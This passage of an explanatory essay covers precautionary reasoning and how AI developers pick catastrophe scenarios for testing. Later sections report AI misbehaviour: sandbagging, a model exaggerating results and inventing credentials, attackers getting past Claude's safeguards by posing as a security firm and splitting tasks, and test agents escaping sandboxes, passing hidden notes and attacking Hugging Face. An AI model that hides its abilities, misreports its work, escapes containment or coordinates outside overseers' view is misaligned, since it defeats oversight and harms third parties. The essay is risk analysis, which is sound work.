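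Sunstein explains that people still find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains of the same size, tend to think of nature as safe, and pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

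In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks a caricature. He argues that the strong principle makes companies research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, without demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. His defence works well for a new pesticide, where one company can do the tests and farmers can usually manage without the product in the meantime. The principle also gives the company a reason to look for dangers it might otherwise prefer not to know about.

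A strong precautionary principle works less well when people disagree about who is proposing something dangerous. In 2002 it could equally have required Saddam Hussein to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction or George W. Bush to prove that an invasion would be safe. Neither could have done so, and the principle provides no way to decide which of them had to.

The philosopher Neil Manson raises a different problem. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid something, an opponent can nearly always imagine a catastrophe that forbidding it might cause. Someone might demand deep cuts in carbon emissions because warming could be catastrophic, and someone else could reply that the cuts might cause an economic collapse, then political chaos, and finally a nuclear war. Schneier similarly complains that worst-case thinking can support any position.

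Planners can answer Manson by ignoring catastrophes that nobody has good reason to believe in. That doesn't answer Sunstein, because his examples involve real dangers on both sides. A planner who has dismissed the far-fetched stories about a new drug still has to compare deaths from side effects with deaths from delay.

### Maximin

Decision theorists have a more exact rule, maximin, that also focuses on the worst outcomes. A planner using it identifies the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The planner has to rank the outcomes from best to worst but doesn't need to know their probabilities.

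The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Officials can add iron acetate to the water, but this will do some harm to animals that drink it. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson scores the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

| Option | The chemical works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
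|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under maximin, officials should do nothing, since the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if they add the chemical. So caution about the worst case doesn't always favour intervention, though a rule based on regret leads to the opposite choice. Adding the chemical has lower expected harm if the chance that it works is above 5/12, or about 42%. But under maximin, officials should leave the lake alone even if that chance were 99%, as long as they counted failure as possible.

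Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, agrees that maximin is a poor rule for everyday choices. Borrowing from John Rawls, he argues that it is reasonable under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- The planners have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
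- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

These conditions exclude most bad uses of worst-case reasoning. In Hansson's example, the lake dies under both options if the last opinion is right, so maximin cannot guarantee an acceptable minimum. The case for invading Iraq fails similarly, because a war could also end terribly. For the millennium bug, the conditions come close to fitting an air traffic control system, where testing cost little compared with the harm from a crash, but they don't fit the library's overdue notices.

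Gardiner's everyday example, buying insurance, doesn't fit well with his requirement that probabilities be missing, because the buyer has them, as in Clarke's example of life insurance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two possible reasons for attending to the worst case: a lack of sharp probabilities or a greater concern for bad outcomes. Gardiner's requirement concerns the first reason, while insurance illustrates the second.

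Gardiner's principle depends heavily on the requirement that threats be realistic. That requirement seems to call for some knowledge of probability, since planners who know nothing about how likely an outcome is can hardly call it realistic. Gardiner's defenders can reply that judging a threat realistic takes less knowledge than giving it a numerical probability. David Resnik, who defends a similar principle, would look for scientific reasons to take a threat seriously, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a good explanation of how it would happen. Betz's division between possibilities that analysts have verified and those that nobody has ruled out would also help. Borderline cases remain, and two planners could disagree about whether an unprecedented threat is realistic for the same reasons that they disagreed about its probability.

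Other critics doubt that one rule can cover every case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner by describing several precautionary practices from navigation and arguing that no single formula captures them. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that under a precautionary rule with no exception for small risks, any increase in the risk of catastrophe, however tiny, outweighs any benefit. The paper argues that such exceptions create problems too. If a rule ignored risks below one in a million, a thousand projects just under that limit could together add a nearly one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

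### Precaution as a way of investigating

Stirling thinks much of this argument misses the point, because he sees precaution as a process for finding out more and being honest about what nobody knows, rather than as a rule for choosing an option. That process might lead to a ban, but it could also lead to a warning label, a monitoring programme or a compensation scheme.

Stirling distinguishes four conditions that planners can face. Two come from Knight, who separated *risk*, where the odds can be measured, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot. Under *ambiguity*, planners disagree about what the outcomes are or which ones matter. Under *ignorance*, they know neither the probabilities nor all the outcomes. Stirling says that the hole in the ozone layer and mad cow disease were cases of ignorance, because the way the harm came about was a surprise. He accepts ordinary risk assessment under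 risk but objects when officials use it for the other three conditions.

Stirling wants planners to search for gaps in their knowledge, hear from people outside the usual specialisms, question the claimed benefits as well as the dangers, and be independent of companies with money at stake. He also wants them to compare several options. Doctors once used diagnostic X-rays too freely, and he says nobody had looked hard enough at the alternatives.

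Stirling insists that planners should apply precaution to every option, including doing nothing. This answers part of Sunstein's objection, since planners can examine the dangers of acting and of not acting without forbidding either option. It would also have required Bush and Blair to examine the dangers of a war as closely as the dangers of waiting. And it answers Furedi's complaint about ignorance, because planners respond to a gap in knowledge by trying to fill it.

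But the process includes no rule for when planners should stop investigating or what they should do if they still disagree, and there may not be time for it in an epidemic. In most of Stirling's historical examples, such as asbestos and lead in petrol, the early warnings also turned out to be right. Planners would need to know about the false alarms as well to judge how much weight to give a warning. A regulator who prefers false alarms to missed dangers may be right about pesticides, where a false alarm usually means that farmers buy something else. Other false alarms do far more harm, as when mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons were used to justify the 2003 invasion.

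### Pascal's mugging

Sunstein and Schneier would rather weigh costs against benefits, which is usually done by calculating expected harm. But expected harm can also justify extreme measures when the possible loss is large enough, even if that loss is very unlikely. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason to believe in God.

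Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and says that he will otherwise use magical powers to kill 10²¹ people, far more than have ever lived. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion billion, or 10⁻¹⁸. The expected number of deaths if you refuse is

10⁻¹⁸ × 10²¹ = 1,000

By this calculation, you should pay the stranger. If you assign his threat a lower probability, he can threaten a greater harm. He doesn't need any evidence, as long as your probability stays above zero and falls more slowly than the threatened harm grows.

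It doesn't help much to reply, as Manson might, that the stranger could just as easily kill everyone if you *do* pay, because the two possibilities cancel out only if they are exactly equally likely. A difference of 10⁻²⁰ between their probabilities would still be worth ten lives.

The same thing can happen without a mugger. Suppose an epidemic that kills 1,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic only five times less likely. The expected deaths per year from epidemics of each size are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The largest size always contributes more than all the smaller ones together, so the total depends mostly on the largest size the analyst includes.

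A possibilistic thinker who acts on the worst case without asking about its probability would hand over the money even sooner. So Furedi is right that worst-case reasoning needs a limit, but the probabilistic reasoning that its critics prefer needs one too.

One could limit the size of the loss considered. If the stranger could kill at most the roughly 8 billion people alive today, paying him would save about eight billionths of a life on average, at a price of more than $1 billion per life. This limit suits many real disasters, because a flood, for example, can't kill more people than live near the river. It works less well for anyone who also counts future generations, which could include an enormous number of people.

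Another approach is to assign lower probabilities to larger claims. It is harder to believe that a stranger can kill 10²¹ people than that he can kill ten, and if the probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, he gains nothing by exaggerating. A planner could instead ignore all probabilities below some cutoff. This is simple, but it brings back the threshold rule, which ignores small risks even when they add up to a large one.

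These limits don't justify ignoring every unlikely catastrophe. The experts in the earlier example who gave disaster C a one in a hundred chance could be wrong, but unlike the mugger, they offer data and assumptions that other people can examine.

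## How AI misuse and loss-of-control scenarios are chosen for testing

AI developers cannot test a model for everything it might do or help someone do, so they must choose which catastrophes to look for. Many explain their choices in a frontier safety framework. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

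The developers mostly choose scenarios by asking what could happen, and consider likelihood later, when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Similarly, a disaster planner could list disasters that might happen, then divide the budget according to expected harm.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit selection rule. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

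- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm on that scale, at that cost or with so little skill using the tools of about 2021, before frontier AI.
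- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

The first criterion is possibilistic because it requires a causal pathway but sets no minimum probability. A chain of twelve unlikely steps could satisfy it as well as a chain of three easy ones. It does exclude bare assertions that something might go wrong, since the pathway has to explain how. In Betz's terms, describing a pathway goes some way towards verifying a possibility, though the pathway may still include a step that nobody has shown to work.

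The "net new" criterion measures how much AI adds to a danger. If the yearly chance of a mass poisoning is 0.1% without AI and 0.3% with it, an AI developer can remove at most the extra 0.2 percentage points. Comparing with 2021 also keeps a gradual increase from going unnoticed. If each of five successive models raised a risk by 20%, each would look only slightly worse than the last, but together they would multiply the risk by about two and a half.

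Unlike the other criteria, "measurable" describes the state of testing rather than the danger itself. OpenAI has a practical reason for including it, since people can't know when to act on a threshold they can't measure. But the criterion also means that a plausible, enormous and new danger can be left off the main list because nobody has a good test for it.

### Where OpenAI considers likelihood

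Each tracked category has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can be connected to equipment and carry out every step of making a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement.

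OpenAI associates the High level in biology with more frequent attacks of a known kind, and reserves Critical for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent". This is close to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because analysts can compare a High scenario with the few past attacks but have no past cases for a Critical one.

A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. At this stage OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI doesn't specify how low the probability of harm must be, so two members of the group could agree on every test result and still disagree about releasing the model.

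OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. The response to a scenario can therefore depend on what other companies do, even if the scenario is no less harmful.

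This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise the framework to reflect more capable models and the environments they work in. OpenAI was still using the Critical rating that November and gave it to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

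### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on written arguments about risk. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company produces Risk Reports and has rules for their review by outside experts. It also keeps thresholds, including ones for automating AI research and developing new biological and chemical weapons.

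A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its discussion of misalignment with a threat model and specific pathways to harm, then argues mostly from probabilities. Anthropic claims that expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that existing protections are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if a model does have it.

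Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a model has this kind of misalignment and the protections fail is then

0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008

or 0.8%. If the figures were 5% and 50%, it would be 2.5%, about three times as high. Whether either figure is low depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, which is why an argument of this kind needs expected harm as well as likelihood.

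Anthropic also has to argue that its list of pathways is good enough, and its report includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient". This is Kaplan and Garrick's problem of unlisted scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. It reviews the model's capabilities, identifies the risks and explicitly decides whether they are acceptable. Likelihood can therefore affect that decision, even though severity guides the choice of levels.

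In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and merged its categories for misalignment and for AI research. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. That reliance matters more for decisions about acceptable risk than for test scores, because outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can reconstruct a judgment.

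In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, Meta works backwards from catastrophic outcomes. It identifies outcomes in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, then uses exercises with experts to describe threat scenarios that may enable each one. This resembles an engineer supposing that a reactor core has melted and then asking how it might happen. Starting from the outcome makes it easier to notice that several routes lead to it. The experts still have to imagine those routes, though, and Schneier would worry that the most vivid ones will get the most attention.

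### The legal definitions

Two laws now limit companies' freedom to choose which scenarios they test. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers "catastrophic" risks, and the European Union's AI Act covers "systemic" ones. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

The California law counts a risk as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched dangers, but the definition sets no minimum probability.

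The EU definition is broader and does not specify a number of deaths. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

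California's legal threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An AI-assisted attack as deadly as the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, could count as catastrophic in California but would fall far short of the thousands of victims in OpenAI's framework. An attack on the scale of 9/11, which killed nearly 3,000, would meet both thresholds.

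The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What puts a scenario on the list | How severe the harm must be | Where likelihood comes in | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | A causal pathway and four other criteria | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Judging whether safeguards are sufficient | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) |
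| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Threat models and capability thresholds | Catastrophic | Claims about likelihood and expected harm | Risk Reports, with rules for outside review |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | A capability that could pose a severe risk | Severe, with a response in proportion | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Plans to reduce the risk |
| Meta: Advanced AI Scaling Framework | A catastrophic outcome and scenarios that may enable it | Severe and large in scale | Judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable | Measures to manage the risk |
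| California's SB 53 | A listed kind of incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | The risk must be foreseeable and material | A published framework for managing such risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named kinds of risk, and others the developer identifies | Significant and able to spread widely | Estimates of probability and severity | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable |

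OpenAI says that for the legal framework it estimates both how severe and how likely the harm is in every category except manipulation, where its method is still at an early stage. Regulation has therefore lengthened the list of dangers and made their assessment more probabilistic.

### Testing without safeguards

After choosing a scenario, evaluators have to decide how capable an attacker to assume. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. It uses the most capable settings and the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and helps it carry out long tasks). If the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should also consider training it further, as an attacker could.

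This is a worst-case assumption about the safeguards, made so that a refusal doesn't look like an inability. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 60% of attempts when nothing stops it, and the safeguards block 95% of attempts. A single attempt then has a 3% chance of success, which may seem reassuring. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

of succeeding at least once. If someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards, one attempt is enough to have a 60% chance.

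The 60% figure isn't a forecast of what will happen after release, because the company may ban the attacker after three failed attempts and most users don't want to attack anyone. OpenAI judges the safeguards separately, so the test is useful as long as nobody mistakes its result for an assessment of the safeguards.

These tests also assume an attacker less extreme than the worst imaginable. OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects attackers to get out of the model, given the access they will have. It treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later build a better scaffold. Even a test that makes pessimistic assumptions about refusals can still underestimate what a patient attacker could do a year later.

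### When OpenAI cannot rule a capability out

Test results are often unclear, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a capability as present because it could not rule it out. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

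OpenAI did the same at the Critical level on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

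The wording of that threshold helps explain why OpenAI didn't wait. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The most direct test would be to let the model attack real power grids or banks, but evaluators have to use safer substitutes, which leave some doubt about what the model could do to the real targets.

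OpenAI did not act on Astra merely because it knew too little, since its tests showed strong performance and it also had the opinions of experts. That evidence distinguishes its decision from the case for invading Iraq, where Furedi found that a lack of knowledge became a reason to act, although the rule seems at first sight to have the same fault. Schneier's objection also seems at first to apply to the rule, because nobody can prove that a capability is completely absent.

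OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. They work like a medical screening test. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous capability, and a screening test flags 95% of those that have it and 30% of those that don't. The chance that a flagged model really has the capability is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.26

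A model the test does not flag has a less than 1% chance of having the dangerous capability. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged models would be false alarms, but treating them all as dangerous could still make sense. If safeguards cost $50 million and would avoid $1 billion of expected harm from a model that has the capability, they are worth adding whenever the chance that a model has it is above 5%. The same calculation applies to evacuating a city before a hurricane.

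Whether a developer "cannot rule out" a capability depends on a probability threshold, even when nobody states one. A developer that rules out a capability once its probability falls below 10% will act less often than one that requires a probability below 1%. OpenAI's framework sets no such threshold, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it applies the rule equally strictly to every model. The rule will also distinguish less between models if new ones routinely get near-perfect scores on the screening tests.

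Vice President Cheney's one percent doctrine is a poor comparison, though, because Cheney wanted to treat a catastrophe as certain, while OpenAI treats a capability as certain and responds with safeguards. A company can assume that a model is able to break into a bank and still think it unlikely that anyone will use it that way. Even a confirmed Critical rating doesn't rule out release. CNA reports that OpenAI released the Critical-rated GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers.

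### Slow and diffuse harms

OpenAI's criteria leave out many dangers because a danger has to meet all five. If serious dangers had a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, only about 17% would meet them all. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles many lesser harms elsewhere. Meta said something similar in its *Frontier AI Framework*, an earlier version of its policy, and added that it assessed more risks than the framework covered.

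Harms that build up from many small events are the easiest to miss. If criminals used AI to commit a million frauds costing $200,000 each, the losses would total $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's severity criterion. But banks and police could respond as the losses grew, so the frauds would probably not count as instantaneous or irremediable. They would not meet California's definition either, because no single incident would cause close to $1 billion in damage.

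A sensible reason to prioritize sudden harms is that people can often fix a slow problem after it appears, as with the library's overdue notices and the millennium bug, but they can't take back a released virus. However, they can fix only the problems they notice. The Sheffield laboratory sent out wrong screening results for months, and an AI model that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people might be just as hard to catch.

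The criterion allows some slow harms. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration of research would be hard to follow and might be impossible to remedy. The acceleration might take months, and OpenAI's oversight methods might no longer work by the end.

Some harms also depend too much on their setting to show up in a test of a model. In a briefing book for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) analyses AI risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that analysts should often study people and machines working together. A hospital that follows a model's advice without checking it is more vulnerable than one where doctors review every answer, but a capability test of the model would give the same result for both.

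### Persuasion and nuclear weapons

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of OpenAI's framework, but the company removed it in April 2025. Its main stated reasons were that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI still prohibits political manipulation and investigates influence operations that use its products.

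In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem, but not that this excused OpenAI from dealing with the rest. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI cares about, so the severity argument applies better to ordinary propaganda than to the extreme case the company used to track.

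Manipulation is one of the four categories in OpenAI's legal framework, and the company says monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for election propaganda, whose effect depends on who sees it and how often. But monitoring works only once someone is using the model, and it covers only the company's own products.

Nuclear weapons are an even clearer example of how much the ability to test matters. OpenAI moved them from its tracked list to its "research categories", for dangers it studies but that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, although a planner who ranked dangers by their worst case would put them near the top. One reason OpenAI gives is that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting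 nuclear material. That second reason concerns likelihood, so OpenAI does consider likelihood when choosing what to track, even though likelihood is not part of any of its five criteria.

### Why loss of control is hard to test for

Most of OpenAI's loss-of-control scenarios are in the research categories too. They include a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, carrying out a long operation without human direction, and undermining the safeguards around it. The company says its threat models for the first two scenarios are not yet mature enough for the tracked list. These scenarios still affect OpenAI's decisions, though, because it requires a separate report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category.

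The legal framework grades loss of control in three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. At the highest tier, a model is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control. A developer would then have to judge whether a model had become too stealthy for the developer's own monitoring to work.

Sandbagging, another research category, is a model's tendency to behave differently in tests than in real use, for instance by doing worse on purpose. It affects every other test, because a test that finds no sign of an ability means little if the model can hide it. Likewise, a poor search for weapons in Iraq could not show that there were none. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability.

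## Whether the chosen AI scenarios are realistic

OpenAI tracks a danger only if someone can describe how an AI model would lead to severe harm. Such a description shows that a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can estimate the likelihood. Researchers now have some evidence about particular scenarios, having tested one in a laboratory and seen others partly come true.

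### Estimates of AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate a risk by counting similar cases, but there are no similar cases of AI causing extinction. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no such laws predict how AI and society will develop. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgement as a number makes speculation look like measurement.

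Deaths from AI so far are a poor guide too. The blogger titotal says in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths to show a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

A forecaster's record is also weak evidence of how well they estimate the chances of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated catastrophes a 1% chance of happening this century, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none happens is 37% on the first forecaster's estimates and 90% on the second's, so a century without any would favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1.

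Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported on in 2023, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

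Some of the spread comes from how people combine uncertain steps. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest with a range of 7% to 35%, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He argues that averages mislead when each step is very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each is equally likely to have a 90% chance or a 10% chance. The average risk is 0.5³, or 12.5%, but in half of the possible cases the risk is below 1%. Although both figures are correct, someone calculating expected harm needs the average, as with disaster C in the earlier example. Bates's preferred figure would make the danger look too small for that purpose.

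With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction is about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance is 240 million. Either would justify taking many cheap precautions. The difference matters more for expensive measures, such as halting AI development, that might be justified at 3% but not at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. Clarke's advice on local preparation has the same aim.

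They also claim that restricting AI could increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He is right, and the objection also applies to people who are confident that restrictions would lower it.

Clarke treats the lack of a probability as a reason to plan from possibilities. Lohn (2026) takes a milder view in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but wants analysts to describe uncertainty in other ways as well as with probabilities.

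### "AI 2027"

The best-known detailed AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company that automates its own research and builds AI far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In one ending people keep control, and in the other the AI kills them.

AI 2027 presents its scenario as both a forecast and a planning aid. It calls the scenario a best guess, but also compares it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is useful even though a real war would go differently.

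The story makes too many claims for all of them to come true. Its detail may still make it convincing, as happened in experiments on the conjunction fallacy. But people can check its claims one at a time.

Two of the authors, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, did this in early 2026 for the part of the story set in 2025. They found that measurable progress had gone at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most other predictions were on schedule. If everything continued at the slower pace, an event that the story sets in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen in February 2029, after about 46 months.

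The two authors graded their own predictions and may have been generous, though they did conclude that their numerical forecasts had assumed faster progress than occurred. A larger problem is that the 2025 chapters describe ordinary commercial progress. Their rough accuracy is weak evidence that the later chapters, in which AI systems deceive their developers, are realistic.

The story would become a movie-plot threat if a government built its defences around the details. It is more useful to take one step from the story and ask what would happen if it occurred. In the chapter for January 2027, the company's safety staff conclude that their model could break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. A real company could ask how soon it would notice such an escape.

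### A laboratory trial of biological misuse

In the biological scenario that developers test for most, AI helps someone with little training make a weapon. The engineer Bryan Cantrill is sceptical. He asks how this would work and calls for a biologist to weigh in, because the scenario "leaves so much to the imagination that we insert with fear" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Schneier makes a similar complaint about vivid plots.

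Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of the scenario. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, so it provided little evidence about the main result. If AI had doubled the chance of success, about six of the nine would have been in the AI group, instead of the four observed. A planner who had thought "AI doubles success" and "AI makes no difference" equally likely would now give the first about a 29% chance. That is a real drop from 50%, but not enough reason to dismiss a scenario.

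By contrast, when the researchers pooled the results from individual tasks, they estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. A tenfold improvement on a typical task looks very unlikely for these models.

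Given this result, Betz would still call the scenario neither verified nor falsified. The result is evidence against treating a model's high scores on written biology tests as proof that a novice could do the laboratory work with its help. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to treat ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025, because OpenAI acted on a possibility it could not rule out, and the trial could not rule it out either. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more.

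### An espionage campaign

The evidence on cyber misuse is stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The group got around the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security company and splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions.

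If human time was the main limit on such campaigns, handing 80% to 90% of the work to Claude would let the same staff run five to ten times as many. But Claude exaggerated its findings and made up some login details, so people had to check its results, which would reduce the gain.

The account comes only from Anthropic, which has records of how the group used its model, but outsiders could not check most of its claims. If the account is accurate, it confirms the scenario that developers had listed, in which AI carries out most of an attack, but not the catastrophic version. Governments spied on each other's computers before AI, and the harm was far below what OpenAI counts as severe.

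### The Hugging Face breach

In the clearest case of loss of control so far, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. OpenAI was testing for a different danger, using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off safeguards to find the limit of their abilities. The sandboxes were supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

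OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for one another in a shared software service, and some reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover the takeover after the service fails, and take it offline |
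| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests with the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

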